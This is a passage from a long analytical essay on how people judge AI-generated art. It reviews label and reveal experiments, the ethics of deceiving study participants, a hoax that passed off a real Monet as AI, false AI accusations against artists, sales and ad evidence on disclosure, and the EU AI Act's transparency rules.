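The first experiment used the Sorolla imitations, which were 20 landscapes and 20 portraits made with DALL-E 3. Half the participants read a short text about how the algorithm learns from art images paired with details such as the artist's name. The text did not mention consent, payment or jobs, but its readers found the pictures less morally acceptable.

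Accounts differ on whether the pictures also became less attractive. Bara wrote in Scientific American that their aesthetic appeal did not change. But the abstract of the preprint, *AI Contextual Information Shapes Moral and Aesthetic Judgements of AI-Generated Visual Art*, lists aesthetic appeal among the things that the text reduced in some contexts. A conference abstract by Bara, Ramsey and Cross, *Investigating the Role of AI-Generated Art in Shaping Moral and Aesthetic Judgments*, also lists it. The Scientific American account would fit older research on human art. According to the review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, background information makes non-experts understand a work better and find it more interesting, but has less effect on how pleasant they find it. The moral effect is the safer finding because it appears in all of Bara's accounts.

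In the second experiment, participants were also told that some of the works had been exhibited, sold or praised. Bara thought this prestige might influence people's moral judgements, as prestige often does, and was surprised that it did not make the art more acceptable to people who knew how it was made. The preprint's wording, "no clear impact", is more careful, because a study of 100 people can miss a small effect.

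The third experiment tested snap judgements. Participants who had read no explanation saw Impressionist pictures beside labels such as "AI art" and "good", and had to press a button quickly if they matched. They showed no strong automatic tendency to link either kind of art with good or bad. Bara concludes that people learn their moral resistance to AI art over time. The lack of quick associations is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. The first experiment also has a weakness, because reading an explanation just before moral questions suggests to participants that there is something to object to. A comparison group could have read an equally long text about how Sorolla painted.

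Knowledge of AI seems to have the opposite effect in the Japanese study, where people with higher AI literacy were more tolerant of authors who had used AI. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Nakano and colleagues measured literacy with a questionnaire about using AI, detecting it and resisting its influence, and people who use a tool often may already have liked it. Bara's readers received a specific fact about training, and someone can be very good at prompting without having thought about where the pictures came from.

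Informed acceptance therefore comes in degrees, and a researcher could probably push Marta towards accepting or rejecting the picture by choosing which facts to add. A fair rule would be to tell her the facts that bear on objections she has already made, such as whether the artists gave consent if she has complained about consent, or whether the picture replaced a commission if she has complained about lost work.

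### A study that would measure informed acceptance

Chen and colleagues call for studies that record people's opinions before they see any pictures, and their behaviour both before and after disclosure. Such a study could run like this:

1. A few weeks ahead, in a long survey on several topics, people give their opinion of AI art, their reasons, and what would change their minds.
2. Each person chooses a print to take home from a set of twenty, half of them AI-made. Everyone has agreed to learn who made the prints afterwards.
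3. Each person learns who made the chosen print, along with the facts that bear on the reasons in their survey.
4. They can keep the print or swap it for their favourite among the prints by people. A coin toss decides whether keeping or swapping costs $2 of their payment.

A coin toss decides whether keeping or swapping the print costs money, because people tend to stick with what they have. If swapping always cost money, a researcher could not distinguish people who accept the print from people who just don't want to pay. If keeping it always cost money, people who mildly accept the print would appear to refuse it.

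Suppose 100 people who object to AI art take part. The numbers in this example are invented. Fifty-two choose a print made by a person and 48 choose one made by AI. The coin toss splits the 48 into two groups of 24.

| What costs $2 (invented numbers) | People | Keep the AI print | Swap it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Keeping | 24 | 12 | 12 |

Half of those who must pay to keep the print do so, and a quarter of those who must pay to get rid of it do so. The remaining quarter, by subtraction, would do whatever is free. Applied to all 48, these shares give about 24 people who accept the print even if they have to pay, 12 who refuse it even if they have to pay, and 12 who don't mind much. Only half of the 48 would pay $2 to keep the print once they knew its origin, even though a newspaper could truthfully report that 48% of AI art's opponents chose AI art.

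The reasons people gave in the survey then help to explain their choices. Suppose 20 of the 48 had complained only about how AI art looks, and 17 of them keep the print. They were wrong about this picture, and most of them seem to have accepted that. The other 28 had objected to the lack of a human author or to training without consent, and 13 of them keep it. Those 13 may sincerely object but care more about keeping a print they love, just as some people who disapprove of flying still take flights. Keeping the print doesn't show that they never held the objection.

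The researcher could also offer the 52 who chose prints by people a swap for another print by a person. If four of them accept, the researcher learns that a few people change their minds whatever they hear, and should expect about four of the 48 to do the same. But the 52 have not shown how they would treat an AI print they liked. Asking everybody to choose from several small sets would leave fewer people untested.

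The invented groups are also too small. With 24 people, if the result is one half, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, so a real study would need several hundred objectors. It would also measure only private acceptance of a print that cost little. Someone who keeps the print might still be annoyed to see it win a prize, so researchers would have to ask about that separately. Asking participants three months later whether the print is on a wall or in a drawer would be a cheap and useful check.

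### When researchers may fool people

The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception in research only if the study has significant value and no effective honest method is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain any deception as early as they can, preferably when the participant finishes and at the latest when data collection ends. They must also let participants withdraw their data. The explanation is part of *debriefing*, in which researchers tell participants what the study was really about.

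Under these rules, researchers have a good case for deceiving participants in label experiments such as the one by Cunningham and colleagues, since a truthful human label would require a different picture. Deception is less necessary in reveal experiments, because researchers can say nothing about the maker until the reveal, which also serves as part of the debriefing.

Revealing the origin afterwards does not fully undo the deception if the reveal is itself false. In the study by Nakano and colleagues, AI had written every text, with light corrections by a person, so a participant who was told that a letter was 30% AI had one false impression replaced with another. The researchers had advertised the task as a survey about the quality of written messages. After the first ratings, they disclosed the purpose, asked for consent again and let people leave with full pay, and three of the 264 did.

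That is reassuring about ordinary participants, but it is weak evidence about people recruited because they object to AI. The British Psychological Society's code is harder to satisfy with them, because it treats deception as inappropriate if participants are angry or object when they learn the truth. People who dislike AI art partly because others pass it off as human work are unusually likely to be angry when a researcher does the same.

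A separate question is whether these experiments wrong objectors by showing them AI pictures without telling them. A cook who secretly serves chicken stock to a vegetarian wrongs her even if she enjoys the soup, because she has a right to decide what she eats. Looking at a picture is different for most objectors, because they object to how people make, sell or credit AI art, and a participant who looks at a picture of a harbour is doing none of these things. Anyone who uses the internet also sees AI pictures without agreeing to each one. But some objectors try to avoid them. A researcher who learns this from a questionnaire, and uses the answers to select these people and show them AI pictures anyway, is using their wishes to recruit them for something they wanted to avoid.

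The researcher could wrong participants more seriously in what she publishes. If she stops after the blind ratings and announces that critics secretly love AI art, she uses reactions that depended on a false belief to contradict what these people say about themselves. Asking them again after revealing the art's origin lets them answer for themselves, which is a moral as well as a scientific reason for the design.

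Most of the problem goes away if participants agree beforehand that they may see works by people, by AI or both, and will not learn which until later. But this makes people suspicious, and in the experiment by Grassini and Koivisto people liked pictures less the more they suspected AI, so the blind choices would probably include fewer AI prints. This is tolerable in a study of informed acceptance, because the decision that counts comes after the reveal.

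The right to withdraw can also distort the results, because the people who mind most about having liked an AI picture are the most likely to take their data back. In the invented study, 30 of the 48 people with an AI print kept it, or 63%. If six of the 18 who swapped then withdrew their data, the share would rise to 30 of 42, or 71%, and objectors would look more accepting than they were. Researchers have to respect withdrawals, but they can publish how many there were and at what stage.

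## Human works falsely labelled as AI

On 12 May 2026, the artist SHL0MS posted a picture of a real Monet on X, claimed it was AI-generated, and asked people what made it inferior to a real Monet. He also gave the post X's official "Made with AI" label. The picture was a crop of a *Water Lilies* painting from about 1915 that belongs to the Neue Pinakothek in Munich.

### What people saw in the Monet

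PetaPixel's *Someone Shared a Real Monet Painting as AI and Asked for Critiques* collected the replies. One person found "no cohesion to the depth and color choices" and called the background "egregiously vague, like most AI art". Another said the picture had no clear focal point. A third dismissed the reflections as noise and added that "Monet actually understood how light behaves on water". Someone also drew lines over two *Water Lilies* pictures to show that their eye had moved smoothly around one and zigzagged across the other.

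A few people were not fooled. *Devious Prankster Posts Real Monet Painting, Tells People It's AI-Generated* (Dupré, 2026) quotes the oil painter Kendric Tonn, who disagreed that the picture lacked depth and judged it "not a top-tier Monet" but "a very credible Monet". The art historian A. V. Marraccini recognised a detail from a late Monet because the brushstrokes resembled those of his *Agapanthus* in New York. Tonn thought the paint was thinner than in most Monets he had seen, while Marraccini pointed to its "wild impasto" (thickly applied paint). But SHL0MS told Sleek that painters and art critics were also among those who had sent him long lists of faults.

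SHL0MS revealed within hours that the picture was a real Monet, according to Fakewhale's *The Fake AI Image That Was Actually Monet* (2026). Many critics deleted their replies, and a few deleted their accounts, but other users had saved screenshots. Some critics insisted that the picture still looked AI-generated. Others now called it an inferior *Water Lilies*. That opinion is reasonable, and Tonn came close to it, but it was suspiciously convenient for people who had just criticised the picture as AI. SHL0MS received death threats and later sold the image as an NFT, a digital certificate of ownership, for about $42,900.

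One supporter responded "AI art wins again!", although the work was made by a human. So the episode is not evidence that generators are now good enough to imitate Monet. SHL0MS thinks the brushstrokes were beyond the image models of the time and that anyone who knew those models well should have noticed.

### The stunt as an experiment

SHL0MS had no comparison group. To measure the label's effect, he would have needed to show the same crop to other people as a genuine Monet and ask them what made it inferior to Monet's best work. They would have found faults too. Some of the features people complained about really are in the picture, and Fakewhale points out that dissolved forms and unstable reflections are typical of late Impressionism. Someone who dislikes late Monet might complain about the lack of a focal point whatever the label.

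His question also presupposed that the picture was inferior, so anyone who thought it was as good as a Monet had to reject that premise before answering. People could also give a fair answer without finding fault in how the picture looked. One person replied that, unlike Monet, the AI model had not been painting with severe myopia during an artistic rebellion in Paris. This would have been true if AI had made the picture, and Lessing would have agreed that a late imitation lacks Monet's originality.

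SHL0MS then steered the replies. He told Sleek that many people had insulted him, made general comments about AI, or argued that an AI image was not a painting and so could not be compared with one. He wrote stock responses to these objections to guide people towards criticising the image itself, "granting the premise" that AI had made it. When he got the kind of critique he wanted, he reposted it with a screenshot of the replies. This was reasonable for a performance, but it nudged some people who began with other objections into talking about composition, and readers of his collection mostly saw people who talked about that.

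The headline numbers are misleading as well. *6.7 million people thought they were ripping apart an AI-generated Monet painting* (Lichtenberg, 2026) treats the post's 6.7 million views as 6.7 million critics. A view means only that the post appeared on somebody's screen, and one person can account for several. Semafor put the critical replies in the hundreds. Other reports mention thousands of replies, but these include jokes, insults and people who recognised the painting. Even a thousand critics would be about one for every 6,700 views. People who liked the picture, or had no opinion, could scroll past without replying.

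Those who did reply were looking at a cropped photograph of a painting. When they said it had no frame or lacked the texture of real paint, they were partly describing an image file, since a phone can't show everything that is visible in an original Monet.

Still, some replies can only be explained by the label. One person said that the AI could not tell reflections from submerged plants and was "combining tokens from the two randomly". Nobody would say this of a picture they thought Monet had painted. Another praised Monet's understanding of light on water while criticising the light on water in a painting that was in fact by Monet. So the stunt shows that some people report seeing faults because of a label. Controlled experiments had already found that an AI label lowers ratings, usually by a few tenths of a point, and they are much better evidence of how large and common the effect is.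 The replies add a record of the reasons people give when they think they are looking at AI work.

*How an 'AI' Monet painting fooled 7M people* (John, 2026) quotes a Redditor who joked that the critics were "literally behaving like an AI", because they accepted a premise without checking it and would always find something to support it. A reverse image search would have let them check. Their mistake was to claim that they could see how the painting differed from a real Monet. Believing the label was not prejudice in itself, since SHL0MS had lied to them and the post also carried the platform's own AI label.

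The stunt shows that people who claimed to see AI's failings in this picture were wrong. It suggests that some of them were rationalising their dislike, but it can't show that dislike of AI art is only prejudice. Someone who made baseless criticisms of the lily pads may also object to AI being trained on artists' work without consent, and the stunt doesn't address that objection.

### Why the two deceptions support different conclusions

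The people who criticised the Monet believed that AI had made it, whereas any museum visitors who admired Elias Marrow's AI-made print in Cardiff assumed that a person had made it.

| | AI work passed off as human | Human work passed off as AI |
|---|---|---|
| What viewers believe | A person made it | AI made it |
| A telling reaction | They admire it | They find faults in it that they would not find in a known human work |
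| A claim this refutes | "AI art always looks bad" | "I judge only what I can see" |
| What remains unknown | Whether they would still like it if they knew | Whether they would like the look of a real AI picture |

Critics who reject a human work falsely labelled as AI are acting consistently with their stated attitude, however bad their reasons, because they believe they are looking at AI art. Their reaction is therefore not evidence that they secretly accept it.

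A false AI label could in principle reveal acceptance better than a false human label, because viewers have AI in mind when they respond. If Marta had seen the Monet, believed the label and replied that she would happily hang it in her kitchen, she would have shown that she was willing to enjoy a picture she thought AI had made. Visitors to the Cardiff museum could not show that by admiring Marrow's print. SHL0MS might have learned something about acceptance if he had asked people whether they liked the picture, but he asked only what was wrong with it.

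The two mistakes can also reinforce each other. Chen and colleagues found that people tend to credit the pictures they love to human artists, regardless of who made them. If the same people find fault with anything labelled as AI, they won't give AI credit for the AI pictures they enjoy, and they will hold some human pictures wrongly labelled as AI against it. They could then keep a low opinion of AI art even after enjoying a good deal of it. Reliable labels would help with the first mistake. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether disclosure changes people's choices most for works they had liked and believed to be human.

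### Art students who took human works for AI

A small study found a similar pattern without any deception. In *Distinguishing Human from Machine*, Razak (2026) showed twelve pictures, six by people and six by AI, to 33 high-school students who had taken art courses in Montgomery County. The students guessed who had made each one, said how confident they were, and rated its creativity out of five. They recognised 70% of the human works but only half of the AI ones, no better than chance.

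| Average creativity rating | Students thought a person made it | Students thought AI made it |
|---|---|---|
| Works by people | 4.16 | 2.92 |
| Works by AI | 3.40 | 2.40 |

Human works scored 1.24 points lower when students took them for AI. Razak concludes that the "perceived label" was the main cause of low scores, but the students saw no labels. They may have rated a picture as less creative because they thought AI had made it, or suspected AI because the picture struck them as unoriginal. The two columns also contain different mixes of pictures. Students identified one human work correctly 97% of the time, so its scores rarely appear in the right-hand column, while works that resemble typical AI art appear there more often.

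Who actually made a picture also seems to have affected its score. Human works scored 0.76 points higher than AI works among pictures that students credited to people, and 0.52 points higher among those they credited to AI. With only six pictures of each kind, these differences could just reflect which pictures Razak chose.

Reporters covering the Monet stunt confused guesses with labels in the same way. In Grassini and Koivisto's 2024 study, the researchers never told participants which pictures AI had made, but Lichtenberg and PetaPixel both wrote that participants marked pictures down after learning that AI had made them.

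### What wrong accusations cost artists

Living artists have more to lose from a false AI label than Monet does. In December 2022 the Vietnamese artist Ben Moran posted the fantasy picture *A Muse in Warzone* to r/Art, a Reddit forum with nearly 22 million members that forbids AI art. The moderators removed it and banned Moran, who offered to send them the original Photoshop file. According to Hyperallergic's *Artist Banned From Subreddit Over Work Resembling AI Art*, one moderator replied that the picture was "so obviously an AI-prompted design" that it didn't matter whether Moran had painted it, and told Moran to "find a different style".

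The moderators of an art subreddit enforced its rule against AI art by judging how a picture looked instead of how it was made, and so banned Moran, an artist who opposes AI art. According to PC Gamer's *Artist banned from art subreddit because their work looked AI-generated*, Moran was the lead artist of a commercial studio and had finished the picture as a possible book cover. The moderators upheld the ban after protests because they did not want to give in to what they called online trolls.

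Such accusations have continued as AI pictures have improved. The YouTuber Benn Jordan hired a comic-book illustrator for a video in 2026, and commenters called the drawings AI slop. In *Not Everything is AI Art*, Jordan gives only the illustrator's first name, Steve, because the claims might harm his reputation. The accusation therefore cost Steve public credit for work he had done by hand. (Jordan admits that a couple of licensed AI images had slipped into earlier videos without his noticing.)

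Other cases are never resolved. Creative Bloq's *The Square Enix AI fiasco convinces me we all need to start* describes a *Kingdom Hearts* game cover on which Donald Duck has three fingers on one hand and four on the other. The publisher, Square Enix, blames human error and denies using AI. Outsiders can't check this, and people remained suspicious after three revised versions.

Some Chinese communities where customers commission anime-style drawings have developed a trial for such disputes. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026), in *But Can You Draw It Live?*, interviewed 17 people who had taken part in an *AI duidu*, or AI bet. It usually works like this:

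1. Someone accuses an artist of using AI, and either side proposes a bet.
2. Both sides agree on rules and often deposit money with an intermediary, commonly two or three times the artist's usual price.
3. The artist draws a new picture on a livestream. The accuser sets the subject, often only after the stream has begun.
4. Experienced artists and customers compare the two pictures and vote on whether AI made the disputed one.

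Accusers won most of these bets, one of them by 157 of 202 votes. This may be because many of the accused had used AI, and one interviewee thought people seldom challenged artists whose work had no visible problems. But nobody can count the wrongful verdicts, because nobody has an independent record of how the artists made the disputed pictures. The livestream tests whether someone can draw in a similar way under pressure, so a skilled artist who used AI to save time could pass, and an honest one could fail through nerves. One accused artist drew for four hours after a full day's work, and said viewers' mockery had hurt her concentration.

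Refusing to take part can look like guilt. Another artist went to the police about the harassment that followed her case, and they opened an investigation. Shen and colleagues found that the communities put a lot of effort into punishing suspected AI users but had few ways to restore the reputation of artists they had wrongly accused.

The customers' main complaint was that artists misrepresented their time and effort. One artist sympathised with them, although she had lost a bet herself. She imagined a buyer who says, "I accept the piece, I am happy, I post it online," then hears that it is AI and feels cheated. This buyer accepts the drawing as an artist's work, and stops accepting it when she no longer believes an artist made it. If the accusation is false, she loses her pleasure in a drawing that was exactly what she paid for.

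Artists in these communities now keep sketches, project files and recordings in case they have to defend themselves. They also have a reason not to experiment, because a sudden change of style can attract suspicion. An artist who followed the moderator's advice to Moran might only invite another accusation.

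## Sales, streams and disclosure rules

Sales and audience figures are useful evidence because people spend money or time on the work, but they measure informed acceptance only where people knew that AI made it. A collector who buys an AI-made work at an auction of AI art has accepted it about as clearly as anyone can. A commuter who doesn't skip an AI-made song on a playlist has accepted much less, because she probably thinks a band recorded it.

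### Buyers who knew

Christie's held its first auction devoted to AI art online from 20 February to 5 March 2025. Bidders must have known the art involved AI, since the sale's web page presents AI as its theme (Christie's, *Augmented Intelligence*, 2025). The auction sold 28 of its 34 lots for $728,784, against a low estimate of $600,000 (Brady, *Christie's AI art auction outpaces expectations, bringing in more than $728,000*, 2025).

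Comparing the total with the estimate makes the sale look more successful than it was, because the total includes Christie's fees and the estimate does not. The prices Brady lists are all consistent with a 26% fee. Without the fee, the total is about $578,000, slightly less than the low estimate. Gulf News' *Christie's first AI art auction sees hits... and plenty of misses* counts 14 lots that drew no qualifying bids or sold for less than the minimum estimate. Refik Anadol's moving picture, made from satellite imagery of Earth and International Space Station photographs, brought in 38% of the money. The other 27 works sold for an average of about $16,700, and a few of them were hardly AI-made art in the current sense. Charles Csuri, for example, made his ink drawing in 1966 with the help of a mathematical function.

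Smithsonian magazine's *Artists Sign Open Letter Protesting Christie's Upcoming All-A.I. Art Auction* reports that more than 6,000 artists had signed a letter of protest before bidding opened, and Brady gives a final figure of almost 6,500. The sale doesn't show that the protesters were out of touch with public opinion, because 28 buyers and a few rival bidders could produce the same total for 28 lots even if everyone else disliked the works. Similarly, 48% of the bidders were Millennials or younger, but this hardly contradicts the Pew survey in which young adults minded AI paintings most, since a few dozen young collectors can be keen on AI art even if most people their age dislike it.

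Since January 2024, Valve has required developers to disclose their use of generative AI in games sold on Steam, its online shop for computer games. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) reports that about one in five games released there in 2025 carried a disclosure, and that games with disclosures had grossed an estimated $660 million. This is about 900 times the Christie's total, but each dollar is weaker evidence of acceptance. A disclosure may cover one background picture in an otherwise handmade game, and a buyer may not read far enough down the page to see it. The sales do suggest that many players are willing to buy games with some AI content.

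In *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026) searched negative reviews for words connected with complaints about AI. They found them at a rate of 22.3% for games that disclosed AI use and 17.2% for games that didn't. The difference of five percentage points could easily be chance, since its margin of error runs from minus three to plus 13. The word list also included "lazy" and "soulless", which players used to describe bad games long before 2022, so some of the matches may not be complaints about AI.

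Star ratings are inconclusive too. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* reports that games with disclosures scored 11.9 points lower than a comparison group, but every game in that group had a score above 80%, so almost any other set of games would look worse by comparison.

### Purchases and clicks in experiments

Researchers can avoid such lopsided comparisons by choosing at random who learns about the AI. The most informative purchase experiment is in *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Conlon and Schwardmann had people and an AI redesign simple computer games, such as a version of Pong. Consumers then stated how much they would pay, up to a dollar, to play a redesigned game for at least a minute instead of the plain original. A random price decided who paid, as in Abel and Johnson's story experiment.

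Consumers who knew nothing about a game's designer offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human ones. Those who knew who had designed each game still offered 6.0 cents more of their own money for the AI's, and they later recalled the designer correctly for 93% of the games. They knowingly preferred the AI's work.

However, the human designers had also worked with an AI, which wrote all the code, so consumers were choosing between a game that a person had directed and one that nobody had. Someone who objects to how developers train AI models had no acceptable game to buy except the black-and-white original. The experiment also can't rule out a substantial label effect. Its published statistics imply that disclosure could have done anything from eliminating the AI's seven-cent lead to increasing it by about five cents. There is stronger evidence that consumers favoured the AI's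 games even when they knew an AI had designed them than that knowing made no difference.

Advertisers have tested AI pictures on a much larger scale. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* describes a study that compared ads by human experts, AI-modified versions of those ads, and new ads made entirely by AI. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that in a field test on Google's advertising network, people clicked on the fully AI-made ads 19% more often than on the human ones. Disclosing that an ad was AI-generated cut clicks by about 31%.

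It is not entirely clear from accounts of the study what the 31% fall is measured against. HackerNoon's *Surprising study reveals the right way to use visual AI in advertising* measures it against the human advertisements. In that case, for every 100 clicks on a human advertisement, the AI one got 119 without disclosure and about 69 with it. If the fall is instead measured against the AI advertisement's own clicks, it got about 82 with disclosure. Either way, the most successful advertisement did worse than the human original once the use of AI was disclosed.

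*AI Disguise* analyses more than 16 billion online ad impressions and provides similar evidence without any labels. AI-made pictures attracted more clicks than human-made ones, but only if they didn't look AI-made. Viewers may have been avoiding AI, or the pictures that looked AI-made may have been worse.

TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance* describes a test in which 900 Americans saw video advertisements with one of four kinds of AI label or no label. The labels made no significant difference to which brand people chose or how much they liked the advertisement. If the researchers divided people evenly, each group had about 180 members, which is enough to detect a large drop but not one of a few per cent. People in a study also watch the advertisements they are given, whereas people on a website quickly decide whether an advertisement is worth watching.

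Clicks are a crude measure of taste. Someone who clicks on a picture of shampoo may just want shampoo. Someone who avoids an advertisement because of its AI label may reasonably worry that the real bottle looks different, a concern that wouldn't normally apply to a painting.

### A band that did not exist

In June 2025 a rock group called the Velvet Sundown, with four named and pictured members, released two albums on Spotify. Berklee's *The Velvet Sundown* recounts that Reddit users became suspicious after the group's songs appeared in their Discover Weekly playlists, which Spotify's software compiles for each listener. In early July the people behind the group admitted that it was an AI project. By then it had more than a million monthly listeners, according to ABS-CBN's *'We're AI,' popular indie rock band admits* (2025), an Agence France-Presse story. Berklee puts the figure at over 1.4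 million.

After the admission, the group's Spotify profile stayed up and a third album appeared there on 14 July, according to GBH's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025). UPM's *AI impact on the music industry* (2025) reports that the group's most popular song had more than three million plays by mid-September.

A song's total number of plays can't go down, however many people stop listening, and the news drew curious listeners who had never heard of the group. The totals therefore don't show whether existing listeners cared when they found out. The share of June's listeners who were still playing the songs in August would be more useful. Spotify could calculate it from its own records, and it would come close to a reveal experiment with a million participants.

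The June audience is no easier to interpret. Spotify counts anyone who plays an artist at least once in 28 days as a monthly listener, so a devoted fan counts the same as someone who heard one song while washing up. Listeners pay the same subscription whatever they hear, and many of these listeners had not chosen the song. They had also seen pictures of four musicians. Their listening shows that the music was pleasant enough not to skip, which is roughly what a blind rating shows.

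*Dream machine* (2026) cites Deezer's finding that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks on its service in 2025 were fraudulent. Fraudsters upload songs and have software play them repeatedly to collect royalties, so many of the streams do not come from listeners.

Low figures for labelled songs can also be misleading. Deezer tags AI songs and keeps them out of its recommendation playlists, according to the technology company VIVE. If a tagged song gets few plays, listeners may be rejecting AI music, or they may not have come across the song because Deezer didn't recommend it. To find out which, Deezer would have to recommend some tagged songs as often as untagged ones and compare how often people skip each kind.

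### Books that readers suspect

Undisclosed AI writing has also reached a large paying audience. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction sold on Amazon. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text. Books with more than a quarter of their text flagged as AI-generated made up 20% of the titles but only 12.1% of sales in the first three months after release. The other books therefore sold nearly twice as many copies on average.

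This gap can't be a label effect, because the books had no labels. Buyers may have preferred the quality of the human-written books, or human authors may have had more fans and better covers. The gap has been closing. By the second quarter of 2026, the flagged books accounted for about 20% of sales in the sample, and the most successful had earned $643,000 from about 80,000 copies.

Buyers pay for a novel before they have read it, so those 80,000 sales show mainly that people liked the look of it. Buying a second book by the same supposed author is stronger evidence that a reader liked the first, but it doesn't show that she would buy a book knowing that AI wrote it. Chakrabarty and colleagues say they lack the data to tell whether disclosure would put buyers off.

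*Is This Book AI-Generated?*, a study published in September 2026 by the independent researcher Victor Dibia, collected 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 Amazon bestsellers. In 38 of the reviews (4.4%), the reviewer appeared to suspect that AI had written the book. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI, though that is only 13 such reviews of three titles. Gardening books came second at 5.7%, and their reviewers complained of authors who did not seem to exist, photographs of the wrong plants and a colouring-book character with leaves growing out of its head.

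Some suspicions were certainly wrong, since two of the books reviewers accused were published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. One reader of a computer security guide couldn't decide whether to blame "AI slop", poor editing or an author whose first language was not English. "AI-generated" seems to be becoming an ordinary insult for dull writing. Chen and colleagues found the reverse with pictures, where people tended to credit the ones they loved to a human artist.

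Suspicion of AI authorship did no visible harm to sales. Books with at least one critical review that raised it had a median rank of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, compared with 7 for the others. *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, the most accused book, averaged 4.1 stars even though half of the 18 critical reviews shown first to shoppers mentioned AI authorship. But Dibia studied only bestsellers, so the sample would have missed any book that suspicion kept off the lists. He also looked for suspicion only in critical reviews, which leaves out the readers who would tell us most about acceptance, those who guessed that AI wrote a book and were happy with it.

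Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing drawings, has asked uploaders to label AI-generated pictures since October 2022. Kim, Jin and Lee found in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* that illustrations there received fewer bookmarks after a text-to-image generator was launched. Illustrators who drew characters popular with AI users, such as those from Pokémon, cut back their uploads the most. Some viewers may have knowingly switched to AI pictures, but human illustrators would also lose bookmarks if viewers had more pictures to look through and gave up sooner.

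### Why sellers stay silent

The advertising results give sellers a good reason not to disclose their use of AI, and research on trust gives a more general one. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people who disclose using AI are trusted less, whether the disclosure is voluntary or compulsory, and that rewording it didn't help. They ran 13 experiments on tasks ranging from communications to artistry. Dibia describes the experiments as preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to a plan in advance, and puts the number of participants at more than 3,000. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* puts it at over 5,000.

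These experiments measured trust in a person rather than liking for a work, but for someone who depends on commissions, trust may matter more.

The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* also suggests that people lose even more trust if somebody else exposes their AI use than if they disclose it themselves. Whether staying silent leads to more sales therefore depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose an illustrator would sell 100 prints a month if she kept quiet and wasn't exposed, 80 if she labelled them honestly, and 50 if she were exposed. If *p* is the chance of exposure, silence brings her 100 − 50*p* sales on average, which is more than 80 whenever *p* is below 40%.

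For much AI work the chance is probably well below that. Conlon and Schwardmann asked consumers how likely it was that a person had designed each game, and the average answers were 59% for the AI's games and 58% for the human ones. Sellers can also reduce the damage from an exposure by using several names, so that if readers turn against one, they can still sell under the others. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a report about a romance writer who published more than 200 novels in a year under 21 pen names.

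An author who publishes under one name with a large publisher has more to lose by staying silent about AI use than an anonymous seller does. In 2026 Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after an independent analysis found that it was largely AI-generated. The incentive to stay silent is therefore strongest for anonymous sellers of cheap work, whom buyers are also least able to check.

### How some labels make other works look human

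When only honest sellers label their AI pictures, they can unintentionally help dishonest sellers. If a website has 100 unlabelled pictures and half are AI-made, a visitor who knows this gives any picture a 50% chance of being human work. If the makers of 30 AI pictures then label them, 50 of the remaining 70 pictures are human work and 20 are AI-made, so the chance that an unlabelled picture is human work rises to 71%.

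The visitor is better informed than before, on average. But the 20 sellers who said nothing have also gained, because their pictures now seem more likely to be human-made than they did when nobody used labels. These sellers gain even more if the visitor assumes that every unlabelled picture is human-made, an assumption that is wrong for two in seven unlabelled pictures.

As more sellers comply, the assumption that unlabeled pictures are human-made becomes more accurate and more natural. If 48 of the 50 makers used labels, only two of the 52 unlabeled pictures would be AI-made, and buyers would have little reason to suspect them. Widespread compliance therefore makes deception easier for the sellers who still don't disclose.

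Sales of works labelled as AI-generated count as informed acceptance, but sales of unlabelled works aren't evidence of a preference for human art just because labels appear somewhere on the site.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act contains the broadest transparency rules in the West. They apply from 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems until December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties.

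Article 50 places one duty on companies that provide generators and another on the people who use them. Providers must mark AI-generated pictures, sound, video and text so that software can recognise them. According to COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI*, generators already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and nobody has to mark works that were in circulation before August. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

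Marta could not see such a mark without a tool that reads it, or a website that reads it and displays a notice. People who use AI professionally must therefore add a notice that viewers can see or hear, but only to deep fakes and to text that informs the public on matters of public interest. *Deep fakes* are AI-made or AI-altered pictures, sound and video that resemble existing people, things, places or events closely enough to pass for genuine.

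In guidelines published in July, the European Commission (2026) interprets "existing" broadly to include people and places that could plausibly exist. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deep fake, because nobody would believe it. The invented members of the Velvet Sundown probably would count as one, since listeners took them for real musicians.

Makers of deep fakes in "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works must still disclose the use of AI, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A film, for example, doesn't have to show a warning over an actor whom AI has made younger. The Commission's examples of such works include AI-generated music in the style of an existing artist. The context must make the work's artistic nature obvious, and the ordinary disclosure duty applies if the work is also meant to inform.

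If the harbour picture looks like a photograph of a real harbour, a professional seller would have to disclose the AI somewhere, perhaps in a caption. The case is less clear if it looks like an oil painting. The guidelines include artworks among the objects that a deep fake can resemble, and they treat the way a work was made as part of its authenticity, which suggests that a convincing fake painting could count as a deep fake. If the harbour has a dragon in it, the seller does not have to tell Marta about the AI. An AI-written romance novel needs no disclosure either, because it does not inform anyone about a matter of public interest. Article 50 requires only the hidden mark for such a book.

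Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the code came out on 10 June 2026 and that the Commission judged it adequate in July.

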